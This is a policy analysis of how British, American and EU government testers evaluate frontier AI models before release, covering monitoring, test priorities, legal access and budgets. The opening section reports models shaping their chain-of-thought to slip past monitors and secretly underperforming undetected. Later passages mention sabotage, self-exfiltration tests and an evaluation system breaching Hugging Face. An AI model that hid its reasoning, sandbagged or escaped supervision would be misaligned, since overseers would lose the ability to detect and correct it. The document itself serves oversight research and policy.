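Monitoring after release can catch some of what the tests missed. Prandi and colleagues note that the EU's Code requires it, along with reporting of serious incidents. With Astra, OpenAI extended automated monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools. The monitor reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before acting, so it can detect behaviour that no test was written for.

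But monitors have weaknesses too, and these weaknesses seem to be getting worse. One warning sign is how well a model can shape its reasoning on request, for instance by writing about something else while it solves the problem. On reasoning of moderate length, Astra managed this 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform secretly, it did, and the monitors failed to detect it. A complete suite must therefore also test the monitors, and AISI has a team that attacks the ones AI companies use internally.

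Monitoring also works only where the developer still runs the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it privately, remove its refusals and switch off any filters, so nearly all the checking has to happen before release. The same goes for harms that nobody can undo, since detecting a dangerous biological protocol after the user has received it is too late.

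## How do testing programmes choose which capabilities to test first?

No tester has time to run a full suite on every model, so each must choose what to test first. AISI and CAISI explain their choices only briefly, but their statements and published tests suggest five criteria: how severe the harm could be, how close models are to causing it, whether the government has relevant knowledge that others lack, whether developers already test the capability well, and whether anyone can measure it.

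### The criteria in practice

Severity usually comes first. In 2024, AISI said its general rule was to focus on "critical risks with the greatest potential for harm". But a tester who went by severity alone would still have many risks to cover. Experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 risk domains, assuming business as usual. The survey's threshold for catastrophe was fairly low, since a loss of $100 billion could count, as could a million deaths.

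Testing programmes narrow the list of capabilities by judging how near each risk is. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) limited the first tests to risks that were "both significant and plausible". A simple way to judge plausibility is to track models' scores over time. AISI compared models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%. A rise like that is a good reason to start building a better test.

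UK AISI also works backwards from the harm. According to *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, its cyber staff and the National Cyber Security Centre describe attacks that would do serious damage, then list the abilities a model would need to make each attack possible and estimate how skilled its user would have to be. The autonomous systems team uses fault tree analysis, a method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation that starts with a failure and traces the combinations of events that could cause it. If many routes to harm depend on the same ability, it makes sense to test that ability first.

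Governments have an advantage where the necessary information is secret, because detailed work on routes to harm often needs sensitive facts about who might attack and how. IFP (the Institute for Progress), a US think tank, expects CAISI to build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with agencies that have the expertise, such as the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. AISI also tries to avoid duplicating others' work. IFP considers industry already excellent at testing general ability, so its proposed budgets for CAISI include few staff for that, though it still sees value in an independent check.

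Measurability is the most awkward criterion. One AISI team, which studies how people use AI in real settings, focuses on harms it can "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate". This is reasonable for a team with limited staff, but a programme that chose all its tests this way would tend to test whatever is easiest to score. Political priorities can also override measurability. CAISI has orders to look for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) in adversaries' models, although IFP describes testing for them as an open research problem.

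### British and American priorities

The two programmes overlap on cyber, chemical and biological risks and on safeguards, but differ more in other areas. The table compares UK AISI's research agenda and the list of work on its blog with the CAISI mandate published by NIST.

| Area | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes, with few details published | Yes |
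| Fraud and other crime | Yes | Not named in the mandate |
| Sabotage and loss of control | Yes | Not named in the mandate |
| Influence on users | Persuasion, flattery, false identity | Foreign influence through adversaries' models |
| Backdoors | Research on how attackers could plant them | Assessments of adversaries' models |
| International competition | Gap between open and closed models in cyber | Broad comparisons of US and foreign models, and of foreign models' adoption |

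The American column largely reflects the centre's turn in June 2025 towards national security and foreign developments. Its mandate is now to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves some room for other subjects, but "demonstrable" favours dangers that someone can already show, and loss of control is mostly a worry about models that don't exist yet.

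AISI has a wider agenda, but it may not spread its effort evenly. Between January and October 2026, it announced capability results on its blog for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and a group of open-weight models, and these results were all about cyber. Only two posts in those months were about chemistry or biology, and both came out on 26 October. But AISI deliberately withholds details of its research on dangerous science, so outsiders can't tell from its publications whether the biology programme is small or just publishes little of its work.

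The United States has gone furthest in prioritising one capability, cyber, over the rest. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models reach the threshold. Those models become "covered frontier models", which makes them eligible for early government access.

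The order does not deal with AI governance outside cybersecurity, as the law firm Cooley notes in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). A model that could help a beginner make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would therefore fall outside the scheme, although CAISSI could still test it under a separate voluntary agreement. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration had not released the framework, so it was unclear which models it covers.

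### Which models to test

Testers also have to choose between models. In February 2024, AISI could not test every released model, so it selected them by estimated risk, using factors such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. By October 2024, it was concentrating on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. AISI admitted that this could miss other risky systems. A specialised biology model, for instance, might need little computing power and be far less capable overall than the best general models.

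Both governments also evaluate models that are already public, especially Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use these models widely, and that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI had assessed one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, on cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics after its release in November 2025.

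The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's report, is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release. It rated the model as about equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit.

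The biology testing was much more limited. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, and found that it answered more of them than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the report can't show whether they would help someone make a weapon. Three of the nine capability benchmarks in the results were school-level mathematics competitions, on which all five models scored at least 95%. These added almost nothing to the comparison, but they cost so little to run that dropping them wouldn't have funded a serious biology test.

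The two governments jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Because of how the model was hosted, the testers could run only a selection of cyber tests. They based their estimate of overall cyber ability on one benchmark, ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks each use a recent flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

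Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The testers also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That success shows the model can complete the attack at least sometimes, but one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

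The main use of testing after release is to estimate how long defenders have before abilities already found in closed models become available without safeguards, since it can't change the decision to release. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Testers can reuse tests built for closed models, so this work also takes relatively few resources. AISI measured only cyber, so the same lag can't be assumed to apply to biology.

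### A worked example with 30 days

Tiered testing, which puts a quick screen before the longer tests, can save a lot of time. The following numbers are invented but realistic.

Suppose a tester receives a model 30 days before release and has five areas to check. Each area has 100 short tasks that software marks and 12 long tasks that need human review. Experience with earlier models suggests that a model isn't dangerous in an area if its true success rate on the short tasks is below 30%. The tester clears an area only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 30%, which with 100 tasks means a score of 21 or lower.

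| Area (invented results) | Short tasks solved, out of 100 | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 72 | 63–81% | Run long tasks |
| Virology | 41 | 31–51% | Run long tasks |
| Automated AI research | 27 | 18–36% | Run long tasks |
| Chemistry | 18 | 10–26% | Clear |
| Self-replication | 12 | 6–18% | Clear |

AI research advances to the long tasks even though its score is below 30%, because the interval extends to 36%. The model attempts each long task ten times, which makes 120 runs per area and 360 across the three areas. If staff can review 20 runs a day, the review takes 18 days. A week of screening and five days for writing up the results fill the rest of the month. If the model ran the long tasks in all five areas, staff would need 30 days just to review the runs.

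The tester could save more time by skipping the screen for any capability where the previous model already failed it. If that model scored 70 on network attack, staff can start the long tasks on the first day. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves effort within a single test by stopping it once the estimate is precise enough.

The weak point of this plan is the 12% score for self-replication. If the new model is the first that can keep a project going for days and recover from its own mistakes, short tasks won't measure that ability. The score will stay low, and the tester will never run the long tasks that would have revealed it. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this problem, because it only accounts for chance in a sample of 100 tasks. Adding another 1,000 tasks of the same kind would only make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion.

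AISI acknowledges in its research agenda that its rapid automated cyber tests often fail to show the full extent of what a model can do, which is why it also has teams of cyber and AI specialists probe models by hand. Short and long tests can also give different results. In AISI's open-weight study, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but on the longer test, The Last Ones, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. The short tasks gave the more worrying result in that case, which at worst wastes some of a tester's time, but if they had given the less worrying result, testers could have let a dangerous model through.

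A tester can partly remedy this by picking a cleared area at random and running the long tasks in it anyway. In the example, that would add six days, so the tester might have to do it after release. The results would come too late for that model, but over several models they would show how often the screen misses something.

### Should cyber come first?

One reason to test cyber capabilities first is that they are improving quickly. AISI has found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months, and that the doubling has become faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen since testing began. Another reason is that cyber tests are comparatively easy to score.

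Cyber incidents are already happening, too. During a cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026, a system running OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's live infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Governments can also act quickly on cyber results by warning defenders and getting flaws patched, whereas few findings about persuasion or sabotage lead to such an obvious next step.

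Some of this advantage shrinks as models improve. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cyber benchmark would require buying unpublished flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of building a test around them.

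The argument against testing cyber capabilities first is that it prepares governments for advances that have already surprised them. IFP says that Washington was largely unprepared for Mythos and GPT-5.5 despite more than a year of warnings, and expects further advances in biology, automated AI research and robotics. Biology testing is the hardest of these to postpone, because a laboratory study that starts only after an incident will produce results months too late.

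The US benchmark could miss a model that is dangerous in biology but scores below the cyber threshold. Such cases may be rare among today's largest models, because general models tend to improve in many areas at once, but that tendency is a weak basis for a national screening system. Specialised biology models are an exception to it. A developer could also remove hacking material from a general model's training data, which might lower its cyber score without affecting its biology capabilities. AISI's October 2026 study of protein models found that filtering training data can remove abilities selectively, though further training may restore them.

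Cyber tests provide some evidence about loss of control. To escape its developer's supervision, a model would need to get past security systems, and AISI has planned tests of whether models could steal their own weights from a developer's network. But these tests measure ability, not behaviour. Of the two main government programmes, only AISI has made unprompted harmful behaviour an explicit priority. AISI reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1, and the American centre had no clear mandate to test the model for such behaviour in AISI's place.

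Testing cyber capabilities first is a sound choice for a tester with a month and a small staff. The US benchmark goes further and uses cyber capabilities alone to decide which models are covered, which is much harder to defend. Adding a threshold for biology would address the most serious omission, and the government already has agencies with the expertise to help set one.

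## How early do testers get a model, and on what legal footing?

In the United States and Britain, government testers get a model before release only if the developer agrees. The European Commission has the legal power to demand access, but that power doesn't guarantee access before release.

### The American agreements

CAISI, the American testing centre, gets models through agreements with five developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. They built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to his administration. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the agreements survived. The centre renegotiated them to fit its new mandate, according to NIST, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios'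 *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

NIST's announcement mentions no minimum period of access and no penalty for a company that withholds a model. Meta, which also trains large models, was not among the five companies.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second route for models with advanced cyber abilities. Under the White House text, it works like this:

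1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Agencies put the model through a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides whether it qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
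4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely when it likes. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The 30 days in step 3 end when the model is released to partners, not to the public, although news reports usually describe a 30-day review before release. If the government had the model for the full 30 days and partners then had it for three weeks, the government would have had it for 51 days before the public did. But "up to" 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still be following the order.

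The order also allots no time for the benchmark in step 2. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, because the criteria are classified. A company that asks late could use up much of the month finding out whether its model is covered.

A May draft of the order had a 90-day window, according to Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), which attributes the draft's withdrawal to worries about competition with China. A well-prepared tester could just about fit the 58-day laboratory phase of Hong and colleagues' biology trial into 90 days, but not into the signed order's 30.

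The order gives the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, a minor role. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce secretary, among other officials, and the secretary acts through the director of NIST, which the draft didn't specify, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The NSA, whose double role has drawn criticism, decides which models are covered. So CAISI, the civilian centre, doesn't control access under the newer scheme, although its own agreements still stand.

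### The unpublished framework

The order left the practical terms to a voluntary framework, which the administration finished by its deadline of 1 August. On 4 August, officials briefed selected companies on it. They did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

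According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, fewer employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several agencies would review the model. They reportedly asked companies for versions close to launch. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) contrasts these with early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

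Testers have good reason to want a near-final version, because further training can change a model's abilities and behaviour, so results from an early checkpoint may not apply to the product. But problems they find in the last month before release are harder to fix, and the company may already have planned its launch around the model.

The exclusion of open models is harder to justify. A company can't recall weights it has published, so early tests matter most for open models. Fortune notes that the exclusion covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Their developers were unlikely to give the NSA unreleased models anyway, and American testers can download the models after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The exclusion probably matters more for American open models, whose developers might have agreed to an early test.

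Secrecy may also discourage some companies from taking part. People in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew little about (Semafor, *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner described it as unreleased in October.

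Since then, the White House has announced other measures, but they don't give testers a right to early access. On 29 September, Trump and technology executives signed an accord in which the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Meta has therefore accepted outside audits in principle, although it was not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May. Microsoft had one of those agreements but is not listed as a signatory to the accord.

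Trump has called the accord "morally binding". A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is supposed to put it into practice. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk but did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is also building a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. Testers could use these reports to learn what to look for, but only after something has gone wrong.

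### How voluntary is the American scheme?

A company faces no formal penalty for declining to take part, but Ropes & Gray expect that a voluntary scheme with many participants could become the standard everyone has to meet, and that companies that stay out could face informal pressure.

The government had already used a stronger tool in June, when it placed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that in effect barred foreign users, as Kelly recounts. ITPro, the trade publication Kelly writes for, reported that Anthropic got the restrictions lifted by tightening its safeguards and offering the US government more early access. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

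So American officials have more influence over access than the order's wording suggests. But this influence is a poor substitute for a rule. It belongs to the White House rather than the testers, and companies can't tell in advance how much access will be enough. Testers can't plan around it either, because booking a laboratory for a particular month requires some confidence that the model will arrive by then.

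### Britain and the US-first request

AISI depends on the goodwill of companies, mostly foreign ones. Its reviews before release are entirely voluntary, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, which objects to *The New York Times* describing Britain as having a system for reviewing and blocking releases.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and the government said in the King's Speech that July that it would look for suitable legislation. In 2025, ministers postponed the bill in favour of a broader one, so AISI still has no legal right to access a model. Even with that right, it would depend on companies wanting British customers, because an American developer could respond to a difficult British test by delaying its British launch.

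Voluntary access can be uneven. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September 2026, but it did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which came out two days earlier. According to Kelly, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift". Anthropic had not explained the decision when Kelly's article appeared.

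Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Infox.ru's *США попросили OpenAI и Anthropic отложить доступ Британии к новым моделям ИИ* (2026) credits the story to Politico. The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That is reasonable if a model can find flaws in software the American government uses. But both countries use much of the same software, and AISI's staff are among those best placed to notice what the American tests missed.

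On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in *The Straits Times*, describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

Even a short hold can use up much of the testing period. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, 47 days before the release on 9 November, so outsiders could already test some version of the model when the request became public. If AISI had received the model the day after *The Telegraph*'s report, it would have had 28 days before release instead of 47. The same 19-day hold on a model with a 30-day testing window would have left 11 days.

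The June order could also bring the problem back. In August, it was unclear whether foreign governments counted as "trusted partners". If they do, AISI could have to wait for the whole American review, even if no one makes a special request, because the order gives American testers access in the days before partners receive the model.

### The EU's power to demand a model

The EU has the strongest legal position of the three. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to check its developer's compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer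 that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act gives the Commission power to enforce its rules on these models from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems such as AI used in hiring, but the proposal did not change this date.

These powers suit an investigation better than a routine test before every launch. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing a threshold of training computation, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore learn about a powerful model months before its release. But the developer does not have to submit the model for government testing or wait for a result before releasing it.

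The voluntary Code of Practice makes developers responsible for most of the testing. It treats at least 20 business days as adequate time for most evaluations, which is about four weeks and close to the American maximum. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

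In theory, then, a European official could obtain a model that AISI could not. But that right is of little use without people who can test the model, and AISI and its American counterpart have had more practice at testing.

### What each kind of access can show

Even with a month to test a model, testers can be unable to answer the most important questions if they have the wrong kind of access. For example, cyber ability is hard to measure on a version that refuses to hack. The table lists five kinds of access.

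| Access | What the tester can do | What it can show | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Use the model as a customer would | What ordinary users can get, and how well safeguards hold | Abilities behind the safeguards |
| Reduced safeguards | Use a version that rarely refuses, with filters off | A lower bound on dangerous abilities | How hard those abilities are to reach in the released version |
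| Reasoning text | Read what the model writes before it acts | Why it failed, and signs of cheating or suspicion | Whether the text reflects everything that shaped the action |
| Weights and internal activity | Train the model further, or read and alter its internal signals | Abilities that prompts did not bring out; some hidden motives | What many of the signals mean |
| Training information | Examine data, methods and earlier checkpoints | Whether the model saw test answers in training; whether training rewarded tidy-looking reasoning | Whatever the developer left out |

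A tester needs both of the first two kinds, because a model's abilities and its safeguards are separate properties. A model whose ordinary version refuses every request might be harmless, or it might be dangerous but have good safeguards that someone will eventually break.

Behaviour is harder to judge from outside. When an agent fails a task, its final output may look the same whether it made an honest mistake or deliberately sabotaged its user's work. Its reasoning might show which, provided the developer hasn't trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless. Only someone who knows about the training can check that. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR got access to the model's full reasoning and also asked OpenAI about the model's training, because the reasoning alone would have been weaker evidence.

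Information about a model's training usually comes from the developer, and outside testers can rarely verify it. A specific written answer is more useful than a general assurance, because the company would at least risk its reputation if the answer were false. It also helps if testers can inspect a sample of the training data or compare checkpoints to see when a behaviour first appeared.

Weights are the most sensitive thing a developer can share, since anyone who steals them has the whole model. That is why the order has provisions on confidentiality and insider risk, and why a company might prefer testers to work on its premises. Testers can do some work on a model's internals without a copy of the weights. For instance, a developer can let them fine-tune the model through an interface, as AISI requested in 2024.

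Because the complete weights of GLM-5.2 were public, CAISI had fuller technical access to this Chinese model than testers often get to an American one. But it got that access only once the weights were available to everyone.

The access a tester needs depends on the claim. A version with reduced safeguards and ample computing power can be enough to support a claim about a model's cyber ability. To support a claim that a model would not undermine its developer, a tester also needs the model's reasoning and reliable information about its training, and preferably a way to examine its internal activity. If a tester had only the ordinary interface for a few days, finding no sign of sabotage would be weak evidence that the model wouldn't attempt it.

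### Internal use before release

Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Staff may give a model access to private code, research plans and large amounts of computing power, so it could sabotage safety research or mishandle confidential data even if it is never released. It could also help build its successor, and any flaw it introduced might remain in the new model.

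Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card, and announced the model on 7 April. If the June order had existed then, a full 30-day window before the announcement would have started on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff got access.

Before that internal launch, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, to look for signs that the model might act against the company's intentions. The review was a useful precaution, but AISI allows more than a day for even its quickest broad set of automated tests, and a day leaves little time to investigate anything strange.

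OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, ties precautions to a model's abilities. Under the April 2025 version, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for cyber ability, so the stricter rule matters for its current models. The rule's weak point is that it takes effect only once OpenAI recognises that a model is Critical, and OpenAI both runs the tests and assigns the rating.

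Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). California's SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026, required large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both measures would help officials learn that a powerful model exists, but neither would let an outsider test it. GovAI's proposal to place evaluators inside companies goes further.

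The case against earlier testing is mostly practical. A company may produce many checkpoints for one product, and testing them all would overwhelm a small government team. Each extra copy or outside account also gives thieves another chance to steal the model. And early results may not apply to the released model, which may have had weeks of further training.

Testers could avoid much of this by testing twice. Before a company opens a model to most of its staff, outside testers would check for sabotage, attempts to escape supervision and large jumps in ability. They would then test the near-final version for public misuse and weak safeguards, which makes little sense earlier because developers often finish the safeguards last. The first round would need a trigger that a company can't easily delay, such as the date when the number of employees with access passes a set limit. Neither CAISI's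 announced agreements nor the June order contains such a trigger.

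## How much staff, money and outside help do testers have?

Early access helps testers only if they have staff free to use it and money to run the tests. CAISI, the American centre, has roughly an eighth to a sixth of the budget of Britain's AISI. As of early December 2026, Congress had not settled the centre's funding for the fiscal year that began on 1 October.

### The American budget

The centre had about $15 million in fiscal 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that $10 million came from Congress and $5 million was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government technology. Congress made the $10 million a maximum. In the same agreement, it set a minimum of $55 million for AI research at NIST, the centre's parent, Federal Budget IQ reported.

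The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, which is probably why ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year in November. If so, the centre lost a third of its money four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, with $11 million to keep the centre running and $16 million for rapid tests of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. In its May report, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered up to $15 million, part of which NIST would have to spend on grants for the security and location tracking of AI chips.

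*Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the Senate's draft came out only on 12 November. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no separate figure for the centre. A stopgap law keeps agencies running until 11 December, and funding levels after that have not been decided, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

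A separate bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 through 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only sets a limit, and appropriators would still have to provide the money.

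Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the amendment's failure to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by appropriators, which was $20 million. Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needs.

### The British and European testers

AISI had almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff in July 2026, according to Transformer. If the centre had $15 million, that would put AISI's budget a little below $90 million. ABC News described the centre's $10 million as about an eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. The two ratios differ mainly because they use different figures for the American centre's funding.

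If AISI has six times the money but three times the staff, it has up to twice as much to spend per employee. Some of that money goes to outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which AISI and its partners fund to support research on making AI systems behave as intended. By February 2026, its funding had reached £27 million and it was supporting 60 projects. AISI's technical team has also had time to grow since May 2024, when AISI says it passed 30 researchers.

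The difference seems to show in the results. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that the American centre found. This is only suggestive, because the centre may have given the companies findings that they did not publish.

The EU AI Office is hard to compare with either institute because its staff supervise companies and write guidance as well as assess models. Even its exact headcount wouldn't show how many people could test a model. Developers do most of the testing under the EU's Code of Practice, so the Office needs people who can spot a weak evaluation more than it needs a large team to run its own, at least until it uses its power to examine a model directly.

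### What the money buys

IFP has published the most detailed public estimate of what the American centre needs, with prices for two versions. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year and run basic evaluations, including core tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but would have little capacity for anything else. An "equipped" centre would cost $84 million and could carry out every task assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan.

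| Part of the equipped centre | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Building tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running tests and monitoring AI progress | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff and overheads | About $19 million |
| Outside contracts and grants | About $7 million |
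| Computing | About $6 million |

IFP sets contracts at 10% and computing at 8% of the centre's spending on staff and overheads, and the last three rows follow from those percentages.

IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, which gives about $350,000 per person. At that rate, $15 million pays for about 43 employees and leaves nothing for other expenses, including the computing needed to run tests. If the centre divided its budget in IFP's proportions, it could afford about 33 people and $1 million of computing.

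| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff, if staff were the only cost | Staff, in IFP's proportions | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Fiscal 2026 appropriation | 29 | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million | The same plus the loan; also the House offer for 2027 | 43 | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $20 million | House science committee's bill | 57 | 44 | $1.4 million |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 | 77 | 59 | $1.8 million |
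| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre | 240 | 185 | $5.7 million |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 286 | 220 | $6.8 million |

These are estimates of how many staff each budget could pay for, not actual headcounts. The centre may also have staff on loan from other agencies, and their salaries wouldn't come out of its budget.

The $84 million figure is close to AISI's budget, but IFP used AISI's staffing as one of its benchmarks, so the match doesn't confirm the figure. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. Budget share is a poor yardstick, because testing a model costs the same whichever government does it.

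Pre-release testing alone may not require the full $84 million. Only the two workstreams for building and running tests, which total $38.3 million, directly concern it, and even those include standards and research on foreign AI.

But IFP probably underestimates the cost of the tests. It assumes that the centre can use each test for "many years" before a major update, freeing engineers for other work. AISI's experience suggests that tests don't last that long. If hard tests stop being useful as quickly as the Zero Energy cyber range did, the $24.6 million for building them is a permanent expense. IFP also acknowledges that its flat salary understates the cost of senior specialists.

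### How many models arrive at once

Whether 33 people are enough depends on how many models they must test at once. The average is the number of models arriving per year multiplied by the length of a test in years. If five developers each release six models a year and each test takes 30 days, about 2.5 models will be in testing at any moment (30 × 30/365).

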